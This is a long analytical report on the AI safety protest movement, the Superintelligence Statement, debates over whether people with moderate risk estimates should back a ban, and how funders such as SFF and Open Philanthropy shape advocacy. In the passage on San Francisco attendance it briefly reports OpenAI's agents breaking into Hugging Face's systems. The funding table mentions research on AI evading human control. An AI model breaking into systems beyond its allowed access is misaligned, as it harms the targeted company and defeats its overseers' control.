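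Even Stop AI has argued over how much to emphasize extinction. Its banners used to read "AI Will Kill Us All". After members elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, as leader in autumn 2025, the group began to talk about more than extinction. Hall felt obliged to warn people but thought those who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner, apparently angry at the change, stormed out of a planning meeting that November.

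Skeptics doubt that the two camps could agree on facts, let alone policy. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works at an AI evaluation company, expects passionate people with a poor understanding of AI to overwhelm the safety advocates in any alliance. He cited data centers' water use as an issue on which the two sides struggle to agree. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, thinks specialists underestimate what the public can understand. But she wondered whether such different groups could ever agree on one goal, as climate campaigners had agreed to slow and reverse warming.

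The people at the February march in London already had varied motives. Marchers talked to Transformer about data centers, water and artists' livelihoods, and three authors and illustrators of picture books came because AI companies were copying their work. An issue that alarms people in a survey doesn't necessarily bring them to a march. Social Change Lab had found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had dominated that week's headlines, but the marchers the reporter asked about the dispute hadn't been following it.

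The October walkout is the closest thing yet to the coalition McCoy wants. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race, and quotes a warning that AI could kill all humans. But the rallies often gave priority to other subjects. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports that organizers in Colorado talked about cheating, jobs and the climate and asked for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centers. The president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association called for "Schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

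This is roughly what Leicht predicted, except that people with other priorities built the movement. AI safety groups such as Stop the AI Race joined it, rather than building it and then losing control of it. McCoy would say that the coalition was going to form anyway and that extinction is now among its concerns. But the marchers' demand in Colorado is a problem for anyone whose main concern is superintelligence. They wanted a freeze until regulation gave the public a say in how people use AI. A government could meet that condition with rules on jobs, schools and electricity, then lift the freeze before anyone had learned how to control a superintelligence.

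De Simone's approach avoids some of this. PauseAI US accepts people with any reason for concern about AI, as long as they support its proposed solutions. This requirement protects the demand from dilution but excludes potential allies. A nurse who wants limits on AI in hospitals, for example, may see no reason to oppose training larger models. Artists angry about copyright had already ignored PauseAI's material.

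Leicht's alternative is closer to McCoy's than their dispute suggests. He recommends separate organizations that each represent a particular group. His model is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has worked on legislation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. He would also welcome groups for workers and artists. He wants them to stay independent of any broad safety movement, partly so that one group's mistakes do not harm the rest. He also thinks it helps that outsiders would not see them as primarily about AI safety. But if safety funders paid for them, an official would have more reason to suspect them of astroturfing (running a paid campaign that poses as a popular one) than to suspect PauseAI, whose name states its aim.

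### How much the crowds prove

Nobody reported more than 500 people at a single protest, and London has seen far larger crowds for other causes. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, said in 2024 that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, anyone who judges by turnout at a march organized through the existing community will underestimate how many people the message could reach.

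Attendance followed the day of the week more closely than the protest's message. The three weekday events each drew a few dozen people at most, although one was about broken testing promises, one about a global treaty and one largely about corporate power and water. Most estimates for the weekend events were at least 150 people. The low turnout for the walkout at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that a broad coalition can't draw a crowd, and the September march is equally weak evidence against extinction warnings. KQED did not report a national attendance total for the walkout, which took place in far more locations than any AI safety group had managed in the United States.

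The later London march is the best evidence that the risk of extinction can draw people to a protest. Hundreds attended, and all three marchers quoted by Yeni Şafak talked about extinction. Those three may not represent the crowd, and the report gives no exact count to compare with February's more mixed march. Still, the later march suggests McCoy was too pessimistic if he meant that extinction could never draw hundreds, though none of these events shows that it could draw thousands.

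Attendance in San Francisco rose between March and July, then fell to about 150 in November, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in the meantime. Social Change Lab had warned that such events mostly amplify existing movements. The book's readers could also pledge to join a march on Washington. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 forum post in favor of coalitions, put the number of pledges at a little over 1,000 and criticized it for being smaller than the number of people in the field.

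Opposition to data centers has spread much faster. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another forum post, counts more than 800 community groups in 49 states, a number that more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. McCoy and Sherman can reasonably take this as a sign of what people are willing to organize around. But these groups have a building site nearby and local officials they can vote out. A campaign against superintelligence that adopted their slogans would still have to persuade people to act on a decision made far away by companies and governments that no town council controls.

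## Whether people with moderate risk estimates should back a ban in public

Marches against the AI race have drawn a few hundred people at most, but tens of thousands have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan had "strong public buy-in".

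The preamble lists dangers from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to possible human extinction, but gives no probability for any of them. The statement also does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how. Someone with a P(doom) of 10 percent can therefore agree with every word, and so can someone at 95 percent. People in the field disagree about whether those at 10 percent should say publicly that they agree.

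### Who signed and who did not

TPUSA, a conservative American youth organization, reported more than 29,000 early signatures and named Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and the Virgin founder Richard Branson among the signatories. PC Gamer's *One thing most of us seem to agree on* said supporters ranged from Stephen Fry to Steve Bannon. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from an identically worded petition by the campaign group Ekō. In the institute's polling, 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

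Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, invited the head of every American frontier AI company to sign, and none did. Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman had signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Tegmark used this difference to divide the field into two camps. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They think someone will inevitably build it, for example because of capitalism or China, and would rather their own company or country built it first. People in Camp B say "don't race", because they expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable or to lead to tyranny, disempowerment or extinction.

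Tegmark wrote that Camp A also tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those American regulators apply to new medicines. Under such standards, companies could keep building powerful AI tools, but nobody could build superintelligence until it met them, which might never happen. Tegmark said most decision-makers had not noticed this division and thought people were simply for or against AI. A key goal of the statement was to make them aware of it.

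Some commenters welcomed this. One thought the old alliance had depended on confusing two aims, because some members wanted to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and others did not. Others accepted that the disagreement was real but disliked being asked to pick a side. Raemon, a LessWrong user, worried that the title would make the groups more rigid and leave less room for nuanced views. Another commenter on Tegmark's post described the field as a lot of confused people in a complex domain who happened to disagree about one policy and could still change their minds.

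Raemon also pointed out that the division does not distinguish between never building superintelligence and waiting until it is safe. Supporters of the statement replied that the distinction makes no practical difference yet. Stop AI holds the first view and PauseAI the second, but both need a moratorium to get what they want.

Some people would welcome a halt that applied to everyone but would not stop alone, and they are harder to place. A commenter on Tegmark's post complained that Tegmark did not seem to understand this position. The commenter wanted people to try for great global coordination while also investing in safety in case the race continues, and did not think a relatively responsible developer should stop unilaterally. Someone with this view could support the prohibition and still advise an AI company.

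*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply by someone pessimistic about alignment, described the disagreement better by distinguishing two projects, an international agreement to stop the race and an effort to make the outcome as good as possible if the race goes on. People who work on one can still want the other to succeed. The author believed far more money was going into preparing for a continued race. If so, even someone who thought an international halt less likely to work might find that an extra dollar would do more good there.

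The author also feared that Tegmark's question would backfire. Sincere safety researchers often work alongside people who want to build superintelligence for the status and have persuaded themselves they will do it most safely. A researcher who feels pushed to choose may side with these colleagues.

### Signing with a note attached

Another LessWrong post, *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* (24 October 2025), tried to get readers to set aside the argument about camps. It said that anyone who agreed with the text could sign it, whatever camp they thought they belonged to, and then go back to making superintelligence safe or to stopping others from building it. Signatories could attach an explanation of up to 600 characters.

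Nate Soares signed the statement but objected to part of it, writing that progress should not be subject to a public veto but that the public was right to oppose this particular race. Another signatory, Tsvi, had hesitated because the text seemed to permit superhuman AI once scientists and the public approved, which he thought would often still be too dangerous. The post also offered wording for people with other doubts. Someone who thought it would be a tragedy never to build superintelligence could say so and ask for a pause until it was safe. Someone with a moderate estimate of the risk could write that even a 10 to 25 percent chance of extinction was too high.

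The notes let people sign honestly, but they probably do little to protect a signatory's reputation. News reports give the number of signatures and a few famous names, and an official who disliked the statement would be unlikely to look up what each person added.

A note also can't help people who reject one of the conditions outright. One commenter had signed the 2023 statement and would happily have signed this one if it had asked only for scientific consensus. But after decades in California, which often puts policy questions to a popular vote, the commenter did not want a critical decision to depend on polls or a referendum, and pointed out that smallpox vaccination and seat belt laws had been unpopular too. Someone replied that public buy-in need not mean direct democracy, only that humanity should have some say in whether to build superintelligence.

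### A worked example

Whether a ban is worth having depends on P(doom), how much the ban would change it, and the ban's other downsides. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without a ban, and *q* the chance with one, including the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe after the ban ends. Let *c* measure the ban's other downsides on the same scale, so that *c* = 0.02 is as bad as a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The ban's net gain is *p* − *q* − *c*, and the ban is worth having if this is positive.

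Suppose Ana puts *p* at 0.9 and Ben puts it at 0.1. The numbers below are all invented.

| Effect of the ban | Other costs (*c*) | Ana's net gain (*p* = 0.9) | Ben's net gain (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | 0.02 | +0.43 | +0.03 |
| Halves the risk | 0.08 | +0.37 | −0.03 |
| Removes a tenth of the risk | 0.02 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Adds 0.02 to the risk, for example by driving research into secret projects | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

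Ana should favor any of these bans except the one that increases the risk. Ben should favor only the one that is effective and has small drawbacks. He can gain at most 0.1 from any ban, because that is all the risk he thinks there is. Two people who both put *p* at 0.1 can also reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, if they disagree about *q* or *c*.

Still, Ben needs a serious reason to say no. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a ban that did 0.02 times as much harm would be equivalent to 160 million deaths. Slower economic growth and worse software would do far less harm than that. On some views, the figure could be 0.08, or 640 million deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay could lead to around 600 million deaths if a safe superintelligence would otherwise have prevented nearly all of them from the start, though few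 people expect so much so soon. If Ben also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, a ten-year delay matters much less by comparison, but the same isn't true of a permanent tyranny.

Ben's 0.1, like Joep Meindertsma's 40 percent, may already reflect an expectation that governments will stop the race. If so, his *p* for a world without a ban is higher. In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares asked people with this kind of optimism to tell others plainly that humanity is currently heading for disaster, even if they expect it to change course.

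### What a ban might do to the risk

Many people who hesitate to support a ban doubt that it would lower *q* by much. An OpenAI employee who declined to sign said there was no agreed definition of superintelligence, let alone of what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general. He thought transparency would be key to making AI go well, and expected a prohibition to lead companies or countries to develop AI in secret.

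*AI pause will likely backfire*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a global pause as highly unlikely and asks advocates to consider whether a temporary national pause would be worse than none if no global agreement followed. MIRI's researchers, who want a ban, estimated that an American pause alone would gain only about six months, in which case *q* would be close to *p*. The post's author would oppose even a successful global pause because of the power a world authority would need to enforce it. That worry belongs partly in *c* and partly in *q*, since whoever held such power might misuse it or build the forbidden system.

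A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed other ways a pause could go wrong. It would be more likely to become unstable the longer it lasted. The bureaucracy needed to run it could stifle innovation and make sensible AI development harder. And if governments will not agree to a serious pause until they have seen frightening demonstrations, it might be better to build the systems capable of them first and then use the lead to rally world leaders. Despite these worries, the commenter was working mainly on international coordination.

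That post warned against comparing a ban with an ideal alternative. An international halt might be worse than waiting to cooperate until smarter AIs could help with safety research, or worse than the United States using its whole lead for safety work. But neither comparison shows that a halt is worse than what will happen by default, which is what Ben's *p* should describe.

Tegmark wanted to build the political will first and leave most of these questions for later, when specialists would write the definitions. He said legislators had arrived at laws against child pornography this way. Another supporter pointed out that the statement does not mention laws. Strong consensus and moral pressure were enough for scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree to a moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments. The same supporter said it was unfair of Dean Ball to suggest that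 the statement was a back door to centralized AI development.

Tegmark's order is reasonable for people like Ana, who would accept almost any ban that reduced the risk. It is harder to accept for people like Ben, because they would be leaving to others the details that determine whether they want the ban at all. The Asilomar example does not do much to strengthen the case for them either, since the scientists there were mostly restraining their own research, while the companies closest to superintelligence have declined to sign.

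### Is 10 percent enough?

William MacAskill, who favors many smaller measures, told Rob Bensinger that a person could logically put the chance of ruin at 10 percent and think only a global moratorium could reduce it, but that he knew nobody who did. He was criticizing the book's claim, as he read it, that the risk is much higher.

Bensinger thought that even a 10 percent chance of ruining the world was plenty of reason to stop racing to build superintelligence. He argued that MacAskill's reasons for optimism all had to be right, and that it was hard to be more than 90 percent confident that they were, which left at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. He later told Buck Shlegeris that MIRI cared far more about questions such as whether a halt would be good in principle than about whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or much higher.

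MacAskill's observation may well be true, but a person can support a ban without holding the view he describes. Other, smaller measures could also reduce the risk, and a ban would still be worth adding if its reduction of the remaining risk outweighed its drawbacks. Suppose the smaller measures brought Ben's *p* down from 0.1 to 0.06. A ban that halved the remaining risk, with drawbacks equivalent to 0.02 of risk, would leave him better off by 0.01. If those measures brought *p* down to 0.03, the same ban would leave him slightly worse off.

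Bensinger's argument has the opposite gap. It shows that the risk is unacceptable, and MacAskill, who calls the situation crazy, would probably agree. But it doesn't show that a particular ban would reduce the risk enough, and a 10 percent risk is a reason to support that ban only if it would. Someone who accepts the argument but doubts that governments can enforce a ban should at least want them to find out.

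### The comparison with the Shah

Even if Ben decides that a well-designed ban would be good, he may not want to call for one publicly. A single signature changes the odds of a ban very slightly, and its value to him is that small change multiplied by the ban's net gain. In the first row of the table, Ana's net gain is about 14 times Ben's. If each would lose the same amount of influence with AI companies by signing, then signing could be worthwhile for her but not for him. But a signature from someone known for moderate views might raise the odds of a ban more than one from a familiar advocate.

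Someone with a moderate risk estimate who backs a ban in public might also help bring about a worse ban than the one he had in mind. A commenter on Soares's post, describing the view of someone who puts the risk at 25 percent, wrote that in many possible futures the coalition to stop AI makes matters much worse. The commenter therefore could not honestly tell people that the race "is ridiculous and should stop" without specifying what the coalition should do. Leftists in Iran had said the same of the Shah's regime, and in some sense they were right, but the outcome depended on how the regime ended. After the 1979 revolution, the clerics who took power suppressed the left.

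The comparison with the Iranian left shows why a person might agree with the demand to stop and still refuse to join the people making it, but not that a coalition against superintelligence is likely to end the same way. The Iranian left helped to overthrow a government, and someone was bound to take its place. A halt to one kind of research need not create a power vacuum, although a new authority with the power to inspect every large data center might be dangerous. The argument is also weaker against a statement that sets conditions for lifting the ban, but those conditions do not limit how governments enforce the ban while it is in place.

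Another commenter saw a "crazy thing going on" among people who worry about extinction. According to the commenter, many of them privately wish the race would stop and think the present situation is unacceptable, but they do not want to advocate a harmful stop, so outsiders only hear them say that stopping is naive and that companies should carry on, perhaps with some safeguards. The commenter accepted that the right policy was complicated, but thought these people were leaving out the most important part, that they would stop if they could.

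The commenter who had compared the coalition to the Shah's opponents largely agreed, admitted making the mistake, and promised to say "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this" more consistently in future. That is a good answer for someone in Ben's position. He can say publicly that he wishes the race would stop and which kinds of halt he would support, and still decline to sign a statement that doesn't specify which kind it means.

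Other people think almost any precedent would help. In 2026 the podcaster Liron Shapira welcomed an American government ban on Fable, an Anthropic model. An interviewer in Shapira's *Why I'm happy the US government banned*, summarizing his position, said he would be glad even if the ban turned out to be "totally boneheaded", because nobody could still claim that governments would never act. This makes sense if the main obstacle to a good ban is that people cannot imagine one. But if early bans serve as models for later ones, or discredit them, the quality of the first matters a great deal.

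### Reluctance inside the companies

*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* applies the complaint about private wishes to the leaders of AI companies. Elon Musk and Hassabis have said they would slow down if they could, and Amodei has said he wishes there were more time. The post argues that these remarks differ little from the statement, and it urges employees to press their leaders to sign. It expresses uncertainty about how sincere the executives are, and calls it awfully convenient for them to believe that coordination could never happen.

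A wish to slow down together is weaker than a call for a prohibition that lasts until scientists and the public agree, so the two positions differ more than the author allows. But an executive who says coordination is impossible also makes it less likely by declining to say on what terms he would join. If he meant what he said, he would lose little by signing with a note about verification.

Employees have more to lose. Someone at one of the top companies told Tegmark that he would sign if he did not fear the professional consequences. Tegmark invited others in that position to email him a promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did, with each person choosing the number. Employees could then find out whether enough colleagues were willing before anyone took the risk of signing. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* told employees that each new signature from their company would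 also make things easier for colleagues who had already signed.

The OpenAI employee who disagreed with the statement urged colleagues who supported it to sign. He did not believe signing would harm them, and as far as he knew, nobody at the company had faced pushback for signing a petition supporting SB 1047. Someone replied that employees might worry about how the company would treat them in the future, and doubted that his assurance would persuade more people to sign. An employee can't easily tell whether that worry is justified, because a public signature is permanent and managers change.

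The list of signatories is poor evidence of what company staff believe, because some who did not sign disagreed with the statement and others agreed but were afraid. One supporter thought employees did not know how many colleagues shared their doubts about building superintelligence, and said that mostly former employees had spoken out. The day after signing, one person received an email with the slogan "Let's take our future back from Big Tech" and thought it might also deter undecided people who worked for large technology companies.

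The superintelligence statement could have won over some doubters by asking for less. A commenter on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* suspected that the Center for AI Safety had revised its 2023 statement until no signatory had a major objection. The post's author thought this a great but difficult strategy, and disclosed that the superintelligence statement had also circulated secretly before its release. But the heads of AI companies would hardly all have signed a statement that asked for a prohibition.

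### Refusing a data center moratorium

By 2026, people were asking AI safety advocates about a more immediate measure. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* said that ordinary people "smell a rat" when Altman and Amodei warn about AI, because both men keep building it. Less_raichu, who wrote the post, thought other AI safety advocates sounded much the same when they said AI could kill everyone and then argued for staying ahead of China.

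A reader asked who in AI safety had ever wanted to boost OpenAI and Anthropic. In response, someone suggested testing advocates who say AI might kill everyone by asking whether they support a moratorium on data centers, and argued that those who say no hold a confusing position. A critic called this a false choice, saying there were many policies between a moratorium and cheering on the leading companies.

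The worked example supports the critic's logic. A moratorium on new data centers in one country would leave existing ones running and might move construction abroad, so it could have large downsides and barely reduce the risk. Ana could reject it as useless, and Ben could reject it because its downsides outweigh its benefits, but both could still want an international ban on superintelligence.

But listeners cannot know that. One participant imagined that most people would see a data center moratorium as a step toward banning the whole technology, so an advocate who called it irrelevant would seem unwilling to take the first step. The participant did not claim that this reasoning was sound. Less_raichu thought people were right to be suspicious, because someone who believes AI might kill everyone should want to shut it down, and a stranger who accepts the danger but wants more data centers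 sounds like an executive generating hype.

People who have already called for a ban are better placed to answer. They can say that they oppose the moratorium because it would not stop superintelligence, and point to the measure they do support. People who have kept quiet about wanting a halt have to explain their whole position while rejecting a popular demand, to an audience that has reason to think they work for the industry.

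## What funders paid for and why

People who suspect AI safety advocates of working for the industry can point to the advocates' funders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, were among the most influential of these donors. Both also invested early in Anthropic. Tallinn has said that criticism of him for investing in a technology he worries about is fair, at least under one theory of rational choice, but he denies that AI would develop much more slowly without his money.

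### Tallinn's grants

Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks a dozen evaluators, called recommenders, to judge applications. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization. Tallinn decides how much to trust each recommender, and software then calculates an allocation, which he can adjust. SFF designed the process to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, so a group can do well even if most recommenders would pass it over.

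The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $19.01 million in funding in 2024 (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024) and $34.33 million in 2025 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the 2025 total at 86 percent. SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

| Organization | Recommended in 2024 | Recommended in 2025 |
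|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027* | $505,000 | $2,035,000 |
| AI Policy Institute, which polls the public on AI | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control | $586,000 | $1,133,000 |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, combined | $2,767,000 | $1,061,000 |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | Not listed |
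| PauseAI | Not listed | Not listed |
| ControlAI | Not listed | Not listed |

MIRI's figure grew about thirtyfold, but this may not mean that SFF favored blunt messaging. A matching pledge made up $1,392,000 of the 2025 figure, and MIRI could claim it in full only by raising the same amount from other donors by the end of that year. MIRI had already received the other $215,000 as an advance. SFF had just introduced matching pledges, partly to make organizations more independent, and its software raised the scores of applicants that accepted them.

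The support also came from very few people. In 2025 the Freedom Track, a panel of three recommenders including Zvi Mowshowitz, accounted for $1,561,000 of MIRI's total. The main panel's six recommenders, including MIRI's president, Nate Soares, accounted for $46,000. In 2024 all of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track, and Mowshowitz was on that panel too.

SFF listed most of its recommendations, but not all, and gave no reasons for individual ones. PauseAI and ControlAI are missing from both lists, but so is Redwood Research, which takes nearly the opposite approach. The absence of PauseAI and ControlAI is therefore weak evidence of what Tallinn or his evaluators think of public campaigning.

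Scott Alexander says that when he was making AI grants in 2024, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with more Harvard graduates or with Geoffrey Hinton as their spokesperson. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander puts his own P(doom) below 25 percent and calls himself a boring moderate on good terms with AI companies, so MIRI was asking him to fund a confidence he did not share. A moderate donor might still agree, reasoning that somebody should make the case for a halt and few others were doing so. But moral clarity is hard to compare with, say, the number of researchers another group has trained.

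Alexander may have meant SFF's 2024 round. He was on the main panel, which recommended no money for MIRI, though the panel's total does not show how he rated MIRI.

### What Open Philanthropy said

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, explained his team's thinking around the end of 2024 in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He wrote that the team was very uncertain how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were the most worrying, when the worst might happen and what would help, so it had spent most of its AI money on developing talent and producing basic knowledge, and less on work that advocates particular interventions. In another post he credited concrete progress to people who had worked for years behind the scenes, though he noted that earlier writings on AI risk had influenced many of them. He thought public argument was "a small portion of the needed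 work", perhaps necessary but far from sufficient.

Uncertainty is a good reason to fund research before campaigns if there is time to use the findings, but most people who campaign for a halt think there isn't enough time.

Muehlhauser wrote that the AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that Open Philanthropy's grantees criticized them too rarely. He said some grantees proposed policies that nearly every frontier company seemed to oppose. He also said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI posed a catastrophic risk.

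He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of proposals, often because it was the wrong funder for them or had other priorities that quarter. He said most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong, but he did not explain any individual refusal.

Muehlhauser did confirm one limit set by the donor. Open Philanthropy mostly recommended grants, and the largest share of the money came from Good Ventures, the philanthropy of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures had indicated that it was not the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser said his team sent such proposals to other donors, who had millions of dollars available for them, and that there were too few promising projects. This limit concerned party politics, and he did not mention a similar one on extinction warnings or calls for a ban.

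### The charge that one donor made the field cautious

A critic who replied to Muehlhauser estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. The critic expected other donors to reject most of the proposals that Good Ventures would not fund, and thought an organization could lose its grant for criticizing Moskovitz in public. If so, organizations might tone down their views without anyone asking them to. Muehlhauser denied the 95 percent figure, especially for his own team. The critic conceded that the share might be substantially lower in AI governance but offered to bet that it was above 90 percent overall.

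Good Ventures had also shown that it could withdraw funding suddenly. It had announced that it was dropping a handful of causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise. An organization with one main funder could reasonably worry about losing its funding in the same way.

Yudkowsky had already criticized two Open Philanthropy forecasts when he wrote *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). In it he said he believed that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had made similarly mistaken estimates, that these estimates "were in control of funding", and that both had promoted them over views he considered saner. He wanted readers to check this belief before he wrote more about it.

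Rob Bensinger of MIRI blamed people around Open Philanthropy for spreading a habit of calculating how to spin one's views instead of just reporting them. Someone who knew these people replied that this was mostly untrue, and guessed that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours talking to any of them about such things.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has made the most specific accusation. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that Open Philanthropy would not fund her group "for political reasons". About a year later, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that she now knew it had done so to serve Anthropic's interests. She thought many effective altruists had taken their cue from Open Philanthropy. She did not say what the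 reasons were or how she knew the real motive, and Muehlhauser's general statement does not mention her group.

A stake in Anthropic does not by itself stop a donor from paying for a campaign to pause the company. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, and Elmore's named funders include SFF, which he funds, and the Future of Life Institute. Still, Moskovitz's investment makes Elmore's suspicion of him understandable.

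One person who replied to Elmore saw an ordinary disagreement about how well a pause movement would work, how much safety research people can do inside AI companies, and how likely doom is. Another pointed out that PauseAI US had ranked very well in a forum vote on which charities should share a pot of donations, although it narrowly missed getting any money. Elmore answered that younger and less involved people on the forum liked the idea of a pause, and that the opposition came from the core community in the Bay Area. Another reader agreed with her that having one main funder and wanting to please it seemed unhelpful.

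A 2025 discussion on LessWrong gives a better idea of why individuals hold back. A computer science student asked why everyone in AI safety who wanted to slow AI down did not publicly support PauseAI. Hardly any of the answers had to do with money:

- PauseAI's website proposed requiring approval to train models above roughly a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One commenter said he could train a model that size himself. The site also proposed a ban on publishing some algorithms.
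- The same commenter thought its page on risks read like a list of everything bad anyone had ever said about AI.
- Some thought a pause would fail, or would drive research into secret military projects.
- One person did not think the models of the day posed an existential risk, and found PauseAI sometimes ill-informed.
- A supporter of PauseAI US admitted that protesting felt low-status, and that defending the group in public made him feel silly.

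The most direct answer to the charge of muted views came from a commenter who was glad PauseAI existed but saw a drawback in saying "I want a Pause, but I am willing to negotiate", because opponents could quote the first half against any smaller proposal. The commenter noted that the field had mostly asked for basic reporting and transparency, which were easier to defend. Someone replied that if the whole field had settled on one modest position, it had failed to widen the Overton window.

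People who keep quiet about a pause for this reason are protecting their access to officials, and would probably do so whoever funded them. This weakens the charge against Open Philanthropy but doesn't refute it, because people who feared losing a grant would be unlikely to say so in a public thread.

A critic who had read many organizations' policy papers complained that some wanted safety to be entirely voluntary, or wanted companies to appoint safety officers who would not have the final say. The critic asked another reader to name a proposal from an AI company or an Open Philanthropy grantee that would be enough to stop unsafe development. The critic could think of only one, the California bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety had supported, and soon agreed that even this would not have been enough. Still, the example shows that a group could take Open Philanthropy's money and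 fight most of the industry over a bill, though one that fell far short of a ban.

### PauseAI's budget and the request for numbers

PauseAI US is far smaller than the groups in SFF's lists. Elmore projected an annual budget of $440,000 for a staff of three, which is less than a third of SFF's matching pledge to MIRI. She hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. In her appeal during the forum's vote, she had said the group had no big funders. An online appeal by PauseAI US for money to buy lobbying software had raised $6,375 of its $10,000 goal from nine people. Elmore now thinks having many donors leaves her more independent than charities that depend on Open Philanthropy.

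One forum user asked Elmore for the group's wins and costs, and wondered why she was so confident if she had no figures. Elmore regards such requests as a way to avoid deciding whether a pause is right. She also complained that effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the protests. That complaint is fair, but a donor choosing between PauseAI and another group still needs some way to compare them. PauseAI lacks one, but it is about as hard to show that a research grant lowered the risk of extinction.

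### Paying online creators

The Future of Life Institute is both a campaign group and a funder, and it is much more enthusiastic about publicity than Muehlhauser was. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) said that the institute's "sustained outreach and advocacy" had begun to produce institutional change, and that years of policy work had helped shape the European Union's AI Act. This is the institute's own assessment, and many other groups also worked on the Act.

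In 2025 the institute started a program to pay for online media about AI safety. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The institute wrote in its application form that it planned to spend $100,000 a month. That would come to $1.2 million a year, nearly three times PauseAI US's total planned spending.

ControlAI has sponsored established YouTube channels. Its own channel had received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's science program *SciShow* got 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, said there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from such creators. The newspaper did not report what ControlAI paid, and view counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

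A third program, the Frame Fellowship, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required them to devote 60 percent of their output during the program to AI's effects on society. The Inquirer did not name the fellowship's funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, declined to comment, and Tallinn did not respond, so the article does not include their views on a strategy that opponents blame for the public's dislike of AI.

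Not all of the creators adopted their sponsors' views. Green said he wanted his audience to hear a range of opinions on AI. He had also done unsponsored interviews with critics of the AI companies' hype and with one of the book's authors. He was inclined to believe "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he added that he was a very optimistic person.

Some sponsored videos left out the most dire forecasts and explained how fast AI was improving or how existing systems had misbehaved. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow whose TikTok audience is about 70 percent women, posts mainly about AI and jobs. The fellowship counted workplace automation toward its 60 percent requirement, so a creator could meet it without mentioning extinction.

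## What research on other movements says about radical flanks

A donor who funds both a blunt campaign and a cautious research group needs to know whether the campaign helps or harms the researchers. Activists in the civil rights, animal rights and climate movements, which also had radical and moderate wings, have faced the same question. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the radical wing's effect on support for the moderates, which can be positive or negative.

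A positive effect works by contrast, as people who have just watched activists block a road may find an organization that only lobbies and petitions more reasonable than they did before. Waging Nonviolence (2022) applied this idea to Just Stop Oil, a British group known for disruptive protests, and Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental charity. The effect is negative when people associate moderate groups with the radicals, decide that all climate campaigners are fanatics, and think less of a charity that had nothing to do with the blockade.

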